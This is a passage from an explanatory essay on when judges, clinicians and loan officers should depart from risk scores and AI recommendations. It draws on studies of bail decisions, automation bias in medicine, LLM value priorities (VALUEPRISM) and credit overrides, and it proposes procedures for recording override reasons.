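The judges who did well seem to have differed from the others mainly in how they used private information. They didn't override less often, and they overrode at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no clear difference either, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

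The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors such as a threat to others, although these facts did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, even though the reports had no information about what defendants could afford. The better judges made more use of supervision, orders to stay away from victims, and treatment for drug or alcohol problems. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to race.

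The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next, unrelated defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Misconduct among the people released didn't noticeably fall.

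Both groups counted probation and parole twice, a mistake any judge can check for. The score already includes them, but both groups were still 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone else with the same score.

The economists call this evidence suggestive. Even with about 600 cases per judge, their estimates were too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably, so the line between the better and weaker groups is rough. A judge can't tell from a few memorable successes which group they belong to.

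### The Dane County trial

The first randomised field trial of the PSA seems to suggest the opposite. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

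Judges followed the PSA's recommendation about 70 percent of the time. Seeing the recommendation raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points and didn't significantly change their error rate. An error here means either cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again or a signature bond that ended in a new arrest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that a court following the PSA's recommendation every time would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. The judges' own decisions were clearly preferable for anyone who thinks needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. At lower weightings, the data didn't show clearly which was better. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judges, though that is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.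 These are interim results from about 40 percent of the trial's cases.

The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges rank defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison also includes the threshold at which the local rules call for cash bail. A score may rank defendants better than a judge does, while the rules built on it require bail too often. In that case, a judge would be right to be more lenient overall, but wrong to trust their own sense of which defendants are risky. The lasting remedy would be to change the threshold.

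### Who benefits from discretion

Overrides can also treat groups unequally. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from the tool's advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants got longer ones. A judge might defend leniency towards someone with a job or a family by pointing to the harm prison would do to either. The racial difference is much harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that it may reflect bias.

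Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. So the judges' discretion, rather than the software, made Virginia's system harsher. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them for good reasons that the score missed, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation found.

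In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell after a shocking case by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. But the judges who predicted better than the score also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so greater accuracy didn't mean less equal treatment there.

Judges may also follow or reject a recommendation to protect themselves. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing how much blame a judge risks. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed a recommendation to release has some protection from blame, while one who overrode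 a recommendation to detain has none. Judges therefore have reason to ask, before deciding, whether they would make the same decision if nobody could be blamed for it.

### Overrides for mercy

These studies mostly assess decisions by how well they predict missed hearings or new offences, so they are a good guide to overrides meant to correct a prediction. They can't show that an override was wrong if the judge made it out of mercy, for proportionality or because of what the person deserved.

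A woman charged with shoplifting might score 6 because of a long record of petty theft. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommends detaining people who score 6 even when the charge is minor. A judge might accept that she may well be arrested again but still release her, because weeks in jail would be out of proportion to the alleged theft. If she is arrested again, her case counts against the judge in the data, even though the judge never disputed the risk.

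An earlier study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, found a pattern that might reflect this kind of reasoning. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge was serious. Both are mistakes as predictions. Releasing people who face minor charges can still be defended as proportionate, but jailing low-risk people because the charge is serious can't be justified as what they deserve, since no court has yet found them guilty.

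A strong reply to this is that in both studies, the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases the shoplifter out of mercy exceeds their authority, however kind the motive. Such laws also have a moral purpose. If judges may weigh whatever moves them, a defendant's freedom depends on which judge is on duty, and the Virginia findings suggest that judges don't show sympathy equally to all defendants.

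Mercy is also an unlikely explanation for most of the bad overrides in the mid-Atlantic city. In every 100 cases, judges were harsher than the recommendation in about 10 and more lenient in about 8. Some of the harshness may have been unintended, because the count includes defendants who stayed in jail only because they couldn't pay bail. But mercy doesn't explain jailing people because a stranger committed a murder. Angelova and colleagues also compared judges with the score within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or severity of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the score. If the judges had just been lenient with the young, for example, they should have done much better when compared with the score on young defendants alone.

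Even a law that lets judges consider only risk leaves room for some moral disagreement. A judge who thinks needless jailing is much worse than a missed hearing can release more people at every level of risk without considering anything else about them, and the economists' method doesn't count this as an error. But the earlier objection to judges applying private thresholds still applies.

Sentencing law gives judges more freedom. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, which makes it hard to apply the same test to them. If a judge gives a high-risk 19-year-old a short sentence because he is less to blame than an adult of 40, reoffending figures can't prove the sentence wrong, but they can show the likely harm to other people. A merciful judge should want to know about that harm before deciding.

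### A procedure for overriding

Most of the judges in the largest study predicted less accurately than the risk score. A judge without evidence of being an exception should therefore override a prediction only because of a specific fact that someone else could check. Four steps help separate good reasons for an override from bad ones.

1. **Name the reason.** Put it in one sentence and decide whether it concerns risk or something else. "Something about him worries me" isn't a reason yet.
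2. **Check that the law permits it.** Where bail law allows only risk to count, a reason based on mercy or desert fails here. A judge who thinks the law itself is unjust can say so on the record and apply it, or press for a change, but shouldn't disguise mercy as a prediction.
3. **Check that the score doesn't already count it.** This applies to reasons about risk. A moral reason can properly use a fact that is already in the score, because it uses the fact for a different purpose.
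4. **Record it.** Write down the recommendation, the decision, the reason and the evidence for it before anyone knows how the case turns out.

Here is how some possible reasons fare in the case of the burglary defendant with a score of 4:

| Reason | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital records show that he was a patient on the day he missed court | A good reason to treat him as a lower risk |
| He has another charge pending | Fails step 3 |
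| He is 19 and less to blame than an older man | Fails step 2 at a bail hearing where only risk counts. It can be a good reason at sentencing, even if the score treats youth as a risk |
| Another defendant on release killed someone last week | Fails step 1, because it isn't about him |

Harsher overrides need more care than lenient ones, because a judge may later learn that releasing someone was a mistake but will never learn that jailing someone was. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers need a supervisor's approval before they recommend an override, and nearly all the overrides they recommend are towards detention. Judges have no such supervisor, but they could ask a colleague to read their reason before they jail someone whose score supports release.

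Courts should also pool these records, since one judge has too few cases to learn much from. If judges across a county released 200 people over two years because a relative promised to bring them to court, the courts can compare how many appeared with how many the scores predicted would. Judges should stop counting such promises if they made no difference, but if the difference was large, the promises are worth adding to the score.

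## Departing from an AI recommendation in patient care

A doctor who disagrees with software usually has more information than a bail judge in the same position, because the doctor can examine the patient again and ask what the patient wants.

Suppose an ambulance brings a 34-year-old woman to an emergency department late at night. She had sent her sister a message saying that she didn't want to live any more. She now says that she was drunk and upset about losing her job, doesn't intend to harm herself and wants to go home. The hospital has a language model that reads patients' records and suggests what to do next. It puts her risk of a suicide attempt in the next month at 8 percent and recommends an involuntary psychiatric hold, which would keep her in hospital against her will for a short assessment. The psychiatrist on duty thinks this would be wrong. (The patient and her risk figures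 are invented.)

A clinician who is considering departing from an AI recommendation can check the facts, separate the medical prediction from the value judgement, ask the patient what they want, consult a colleague or an ethics service, then decide and record why.

### Checking the medical facts

The woman's record lists a suicide attempt from five years ago. She says it was a bad reaction to a prescribed medicine, and the hospital's letter from that time confirms this. After the psychiatrist corrects the entry, the estimated risk falls to 4 percent, but the recommendation stays the same.

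Doctors can fail to recognize an AI system's error even when they see evidence against it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as very sensitive or barely sensitive to a treatment. Doctors gave the treatment and saw that both groups responded equally well, but they struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

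Wrong advice also makes doctors' own reasoning worse. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. They averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given unaltered suggestions. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors probably lowered the scores of doctors who read them by more than the difference in averages.

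Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The effect may be smaller in ordinary practice, because the researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have.

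Explanations and references don't reliably help clinicians reject a wrong recommendation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then again with an assistant that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, doctors who thought none of the cited sources supported the assistant kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 among those who thought a source did. The numbers are small, but these doctors had all written down their own answer first, so forming an independent view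 beforehand isn't enough to prevent false reliance.

A feeling of doubt is not a reliable safeguard against incorrect AI recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

Clinicians also reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 assessments of ear images. They were right in 95.9 percent of the 395 assessments where they then accepted the software's diagnosis, but in only 31.7 percent of the 104 where they rejected it. Even professors of otology were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner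 Confidence* tested examiners on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even when the software agreed with it.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found a similar problem with treatment plans. In their 2026 randomised study, 101 American generalist physicians wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4, but they often left out its good recommendations. Some of these omissions may have been sensible. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that doctors ordinarily ration low-value tests and referrals, while a language model can list every one without penalty. The specialists who rated the options for Wu and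 colleagues considered only medical harm to the patient, so a doctor who skipped a slightly useful test to save money lost points.

Still, a doctor's unaided judgement isn't a safe default. In complex sepsis cases, doctors working without AI chose the best treatment only 47.1 percent of the time, according to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026).

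How easily a doctor can check the AI's output may matter. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A radiologist can quickly recheck a spot the software has marked, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as making one. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

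Showing doctors ratings of an AI's reliability alongside its recommendations improved their scores in one trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that were wrong in half the cases. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

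On a purely medical question, then, the psychiatrist needs a fact that someone else could check, such as the wrong entry in the record, before departing from the AI's recommendation. A judge needs the same kind of fact to override a score.

### Separating the prediction from the values

People who accept the 4 percent estimate can still disagree about whether to detain her. By the threshold formula, a hold makes sense at that risk only if a missed suicide attempt is at least 24 times as bad as a needless hold (96 divided by 4). If a hold would prevent only half of such attempts, the figure doubles to 48. Many people would consider a missed attempt at least that much worse, because she could die. Others would not, especially if they think detaining her would stop her from seeking help next time.

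In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) developed VALUEPRISM, a test of how doctors and language models weigh values in decisions like this. It has 50 written dilemmas, including one about an involuntary psychiatric hold. Each offers two medically reasonable options and a reason the decision can't wait. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians reviewed 110 of them. They rejected 60, often because the case was written as a value conflict but the clinical evidence, or the question of who had the legal authority to decide, settled it.

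Twenty-five American physicians answered every case once, and 12 language models answered each one ten times. Nobody told them which values were at stake. The researchers had labelled each option by whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or doesn't affect (0) each of the four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. In the psychiatric case, the hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. If discharge has exactly the opposite effects, the two options differ by 2 on every value, and the method assumes that

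log-odds of choosing the hold = 2 × (beneficence + nonmaleficence − autonomy − justice)

where each word stands for the weight a person or model gives that value. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing the hold divided by the chance of choosing discharge, so zero means an even chance. A statistical model finds the four weights that best fit the choices across all 50 cases, and a further calculation converts them into shares that add up to 100 percent. For example, someone who keeps choosing what the patient wants, even when it is medically risky, will get a large share for autonomy.

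Here are some of the results, in percent. The last column applies the formula to the psychiatric case, using the assumption about discharge above. Its figures are calculated from the weights, not taken from anyone's answers.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Implied chance of choosing the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians together | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 46 |
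| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 76 |

The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70 percent of their votes. The models mostly gave the same answer each time they were given the same case. Chandak and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all the answers match and 1 if they split evenly. The median across cases was 0.855 for the physicians, about what an 18 to 7 split gives, and zero for 11 of the 12 models. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. In their written explanations, the models usually discussed values on both sides, so a doctor who reads one may think the model was close to recommending the other option when it would almost never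 do so.

Eight of the 12 models were as close to the physicians' combined profile as 95 percent of individual physicians were, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro were further away. But all 12 gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did as a group, and six gave it less weight than any single physician did. The exact weights are uncertain. When other physicians' labels replaced the original ones, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, although the models' order by distance from the physicians changed little. The 25 physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, so they may not represent American doctors.

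Even a model whose priorities are as reasonable as any doctor's can cause a problem if everyone uses it. Suppose 1,000 patients face a choice on which doctors split 55 to 45. If they see different doctors, about 550 will hear one recommendation and 450 the other, and those who are unhappy can seek a second opinion. If they all consult one model that always recommends the same option, none of them will hear the other recommendation, even if they ask again.

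Patients want different things from their care, so medical advice should vary with the patient rather than with the doctor. Chandak and colleagues reworded cases for three AI models without changing the meaning, and fewer than 9 percent of the answers changed. When they reversed a statement about values, such as which treatment the patient preferred, 23 percent changed. Some answers should stay the same after such a reversal, because other values can outweigh a preference, but 23 percent is still low enough that a doctor shouldn't assume a model has given the patient's wishes due weight.

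These results apply to the versions of the 12 models that the researchers queried in January 2026. In July they tested GPT-5.6 Sol, whose usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. It gave autonomy a weight of 12 percent, roughly double GPT-5.2's and just inside the physicians' range. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since then. A hospital should therefore repeat a test like this whenever its supplier changes the model.

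### How the setting changes the answer

A model's apparent priorities also depend on the kind of case. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, where a single dose can cost more than $2 million. Every model favoured justice over the other principles, choosing the fairer use of resources in 57 to 70 percent of the cases where justice conflicted with another value. The models mostly treated justice as equal shares, and less often as priority for the patients in greatest need. Equal shares can be harsh for people with rare diseases, who may need far more.

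Claude 4 chose justice in about 69 percent of these cases, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, gave justice a weight of 5 percent in VALUEPRISM. The models, cases and methods all differ, so these results can't show that Claude's priorities changed. They do suggest that a hospital can't use a test on other kinds of patients to predict which principles a model will favour in its wards.

The recommendation also varied with who was making the decision. In an analysis of OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the case named an individual decision-maker, and 3.7 times as high when it named a medical team, as when it named a committee. For example, a model that chose autonomy in 30 percent of committee cases would choose it in about 71 percent of individual cases. The odds of choosing beneficence were also higher for individuals and medical teams than for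 committees.

Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but the evidence is weaker than the name suggests. They compared different cases instead of changing the role within the same case, and a dilemma that reaches a committee usually differs from one that a patient faces alone. Nearly all the justice cases involved committees, so the study couldn't estimate how the role affected choices about justice. The psychiatrist can run a better test in a few minutes by entering the case again with only the decision-maker's role changed. If the recommendation changes too, he shouldn't rely on it to settle the value question.

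### Asking the patient

The woman tells the psychiatrist that she has a job interview in two days and that an earlier stay on a locked ward frightened her. She would accept a phone call in the morning and an appointment the next day. Her sister offers to take her home, stay with her and lock away the medicines in the house.

This creates a third option, discharge with support, which VALUEPRISM's cases exclude by design. Voluntary admission might be a fourth. A doctor who compares the software's recommendation only with its opposite can miss a plan that protects the patient without detaining her.

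Patients may also know medical facts that the record lacks. Zhao and colleagues note that people with rare diseases and their families often become experts on the condition because their doctors have seen so few cases. When they reject a recommendation, they may be correcting a medical error as well as expressing a preference, so the doctor should ask why they object before treating the objection as a difference in values.

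Some patients want more care than the software recommends. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 11 heart specialists and 20 patients in the Netherlands about software that identifies people unlikely to have coronary artery disease (*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 2026). Many in both groups doubted that a low probability would reassure patients enough to go without a scan. A patient's wish for certainty is a good reason to discuss a scan, but it doesn't oblige the doctor to order one, because scans burden the patient and use money and time that other patients need.

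### Emergencies and patients who lack capacity

In an emergency, the doctor may have to act before finishing these steps. It then makes sense to choose the most easily reversed option and finish the steps as soon as possible. For this patient, that could mean keeping her under observation until she is sober, if local law allows it. A few hours in hospital would do less lasting harm than a fatal discharge, but they still restrict her freedom, so the psychiatrist should set a time to review the restriction. If a patient needs immediate treatment to survive and can't communicate, doctors normally treat unless they know the patient has validly refused that treatment.

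Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. Doctors usually check whether the patient can understand the relevant information, see how it applies to her, reason about the options and express a choice. A patient who lacks capacity because she is drunk can regain it within hours, so the psychiatrist should delay the assessment if that is safe. Disagreeing with the software or the doctor doesn't show that she lacks capacity.

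If a patient lacks capacity and the decision can't wait, her values still matter. The doctor should look for an advance directive, a record of what she wanted while she was well, and consult whoever has legal authority to decide for her. That person should try to choose what she would have chosen, or consider her best interests if nobody knows what she would have wanted. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing patients' wishes and beliefs in a profile that medical software would have to take into account. This could help in an emergency, but wishes change, so anyone who can still speak should have the chance to correct their profile.

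In many places, including American states, the law lets doctors place an involuntary hold on some people who have capacity if a mental illness makes them dangerous to themselves or others. The psychiatrist can't detain a patient who doesn't meet the legal criteria, whatever the software recommends, and he still has to decide whether to detain one who does.

### Consulting a colleague or an ethics service

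A second psychiatrist should ideally examine the patient before hearing the software's recommendation or the first psychiatrist's opinion, because someone who hears a confident opinion first may simply agree with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice made doctors about equally inaccurate whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert.

A language model isn't an independent second opinion if the doctor has already told it what he thinks. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, report that clinicians' input can push a model toward accurate or harmful recommendations. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a model should enter the facts without his own conclusion. Asking several models with different priorities might bring out more of the arguments, but Chandak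 and colleagues point out that choosing the models and counting their votes are value judgements too.

Many hospitals also have an ethics consultation service. A trained consultant or small team talks to the patient, family and staff, works out what they disagree about and who has the authority to decide, and usually gives non-binding advice. A consultation is most useful when everyone accepts the medical facts but still disagrees about what to do, for instance if the patient wants to leave and her family insists on a hold. It is a poor way to check whether a risk estimate is correct, and a full consultation may take too long for a decision that must be made the same night. If similar disagreements with the software recur, the service can review several past cases together. Bisson and colleagues propose giving ethics committees training and templates for this, because the records of AI decisions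 may otherwise be too long to review.

### Deciding and recording why

By morning the woman is sober and has capacity. A second psychiatrist has examined her separately and also favours letting her go. The first psychiatrist discharges her with the support plan and writes a short note:

> The software recommended an involuntary hold and estimated a 4 percent risk after I corrected an entry about a past attempt. The patient understands the risk, refuses admission and accepts a call today and an appointment tomorrow. Her sister will stay with her. Dr Lee examined her separately and agreed. We will reconsider if she doesn't answer the call or her sister has to leave.

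The note separates the medical correction from the value judgement and records what would change the decision. He should write a similar note if he follows the recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites advice from Daniel Sokol that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the software produced it. A doctor may face legal claims for following bad advice or rejecting good advice, so a record protects the doctor as well as the patient. Bisson and colleagues would also require the record to identify the person who overrode the software.

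If she harms herself next week, that won't prove the decision wrong, because a 4 percent risk means about one in 25 such patients will make an attempt. The hospital, like a court, can learn more by pooling its records, including cases where doctors followed the software.

### The limits of a clinician's conscience

A doctor who departs from a recommendation for moral reasons may be protecting the patient's values or imposing his own. The 25 physicians in VALUEPRISM gave autonomy from 17 to 81 percent of the total weight. These figures are rough, since each physician answered each case only once, but they suggest that a patient's treatment could depend a good deal on which doctor is on duty. Chandak and colleagues also cite a finding by David Cutler and colleagues that doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in American health spending better than patients'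 preferences did. A doctor's strong moral conviction is therefore poor evidence of what the patient would want.

The psychiatrist can test his motive by imagining that the patient wanted the opposite. If she asked to stay in hospital and he would still send her home because he dislikes psychiatric wards, he is acting on his own values. If he would admit her, he is probably acting on hers. The test is less clear in a crisis, when what she says tonight may conflict with what she has wanted for years. If she wrote, while well, that she would want doctors to keep her safe in a crisis, keeping her in hospital against her will might protect her values.

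Bisson and colleagues describe a harder case. A 67-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer has exhausted two lines of treatment but wants to keep fighting the disease. The software recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort, because further treatment would be highly toxic and extend his life only a little. A doctor who offers the treatment anyway, after explaining this honestly, could be respecting the man's values. But if it makes him much sicker and he dies sooner, the doctor will have helped to harm him. A doctor who follows the software because she thinks people should accept death calmly is still imposing her own values.

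Respecting a patient's autonomy doesn't require a doctor to provide every treatment the patient asks for. A doctor can refuse a treatment whose likely harm clearly outweighs its benefit, and should tell the patient that this is the reason. If the treatment is medically reasonable and the doctor's objection is personal, many ethicists accept that the doctor may decline, as long as the patient learns about the option and can get it from someone else in time. In an emergency with no other doctor available, the second condition isn't met, and the patient's claim to care is much stronger than the doctor's claim to decline.

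A clinician's moral unease is most useful as a reason to re-examine an AI recommendation. For instance, a psychiatrist who feels uneasy whenever the software recommends an involuntary hold for a homeless patient may have noticed that it treats having no address as a sign of danger, or he may be reacting to how unpleasant it is to detain people. He can find out by comparing homeless patients with others at the same estimated risk. If the software recommends holds for the homeless patients more often, the hospital needs to correct the software as well as the individual decisions.

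## Overriding a credit or account decision

Loan officers can estimate how much an override will cost in money, which judges and doctors rarely can. The estimate helps to distinguish overrides that correct a wrong prediction from those in which the lender accepts a loss to help somebody.

### How lenders handle exceptions

Lenders call it a low-side override when they approve an applicant whose score is below the cut-off, and a high-side override when they refuse one whose score is above it. Typically a branch officer can propose a low-side override, but someone more senior has to approve it, ideally someone who earns nothing from the sale.

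In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how bank staff and software decide on German consumer loans of up to about a million euros. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' software displays a traffic light for each application. Staff generally approve on green and reject on red. Yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software. Staff can also overrule the light or process an application by hand.

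One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily last until then, but the rating system could not record this and treated him as having no income. An override makes sense here because the missing fact is specific and a colleague can check it. Other exceptions were harder to defend. The same adviser often heard credit staff turn down a sound business customer because another firm in that industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad feeling about it.

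The interviews can't show which sort of exception is more common or how the loans turned out. They do suggest that staff need to know more about the software, because some advisers called it AI while managers explained that it followed fixed rules.

Reason codes make exceptions easier to compare. A lender's list might look like this:

| Reason code | Decision | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the credit record | Approve | Corrected record or a letter from the creditor |
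| Income the form can't capture | Approve | Contract, payslips or proof of savings |
| Guarantor or collateral | Approve | Signed guarantee or valuation |
| Hardship policy | Approve at a loss | The policy's criteria and the expected cost |
| Recent change for the worse | Refuse | Redundancy notice or new unpaid debt |
| Suspected false documents | Refuse | The document and the check it failed |

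The lender can then track how often staff use each code. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off, and officers approve 20 of them and refuse 30 of the 600 above it. Both override rates are 5 percent. If the rate below the cut-off climbs to 15 percent, the officers may be under pressure to sell, or the cut-off may be wrong for a new group of customers. A supervisor has to read some of the files to find out.

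The lender should also check how the exceptions turn out. Suppose officers cite extra income to approve 100 people with a predicted default risk of 20 percent. If only 9 default, that reason code probably reflects information the model lacks, but if 19 default, it probably doesn't. High-side overrides are harder to check because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. However, a lender can approve a random sample of the people its officers wanted to refuse, excluding suspected fraud. This test should be cheap, since the model predicts that these loans will be profitable.

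### The break-even risk

Suppose a loan earns 1,000 if the borrower repays and loses 6,000 if she defaults. With a default risk of p, the lender's expected profit is

(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 6,000

This is zero when p is 1,000 / 7,000, or 14.3 percent. The threshold formula is the same as before, with 1,000 as the cost of a wrongful refusal and 6,000 as the cost of a default.

An applicant has a predicted risk of 20 percent, which gives her loan an expected value of 800 − 1,200 = −400, so the software recommends refusal. The loan officer finds that her file still lists a large debt she paid off last year, and the creditor confirms it. Removing the debt lowers her risk to 10 percent and raises the expected value to 900 − 600 = 300. Approving the loan corrects the software's error and gives the lender an expected profit.

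Sometimes the model has no input for the new fact, and the officer has to estimate its effect, as a judge does with a relative's promise to bring a defendant to court. A signed contract for a better job would lower the applicant's risk from 20 percent to the break-even point only if such contracts are at least 1.5 times as common among those who repay as among those who default. To lower it to 10 percent, they would have to be 2.25 times as common.

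### Approving a loan out of compassion

Now suppose the debt is real, but the applicant needs the money to leave a violent partner. Her risk is still 20 percent, and approving the loan costs 400 on average. This may be worth doing, but someone has to bear the cost, whether the lender's owners, other borrowers through higher interest rates, or a charity that guarantees the loan. An officer who approves it under the code for extra income gives away someone else's money and spoils the data the lender needs to judge that code.

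Similar applicants should get the same treatment. If 50 people a year are in her position, the lender can expect 40 to repay and 10 to default, for a total loss of 20,000. It could set aside that amount in a hardship fund with written criteria. Without a rule, help goes to those who happen to meet a sympathetic officer, and people who apply online may never get to explain their situation.

A loan may also be a poor way to help. One in five of these borrowers will default and end up with a debt and a damaged credit record. A smaller loan that earns the lender 800 if repaid and loses 3,000 on default has an expected value of 40 at the same 20 percent risk, and she would owe less if she defaulted. If the smaller sum isn't enough for her to move, a grant may be kinder.

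The lender's break-even point leaves out what a refusal costs the applicant. If a wrongful refusal costs her 500 on top of the lender's 1,000, the break-even point rises to 1,500 / 7,500, or 20 percent. Counting the harm that default does to borrowers would lower it. Regulators and lenders can reasonably disagree about these weights, but an officer who changes them for one applicant should change them for everyone.

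### Experiments on lenders' discretion

Loan officers don't have a particularly good record when they make the whole decision themselves. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. Yet complex cases are where loan officers are most likely to feel that human judgement is needed.

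An override is a narrower use of judgement, since the officer starts from the model's recommendation. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used scores and recommended credit limits from Credit2B, a firm whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late. The researchers randomly gave half the companies a slider for raising or lowering each recommended limit and told them to use their expertise and private information.

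Companies with the slider departed more from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of other companies' customers. The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other customers, the slider made no clear difference. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks but also gained more future orders. They may have accepted the extra risk to win business, a benefit that a model predicting only late payment doesn't include.

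The experiment supports overriding the model when it has little information about the borrower and the lender has more. It is weaker evidence about consumer loans, because it was short and covered only credit between businesses. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

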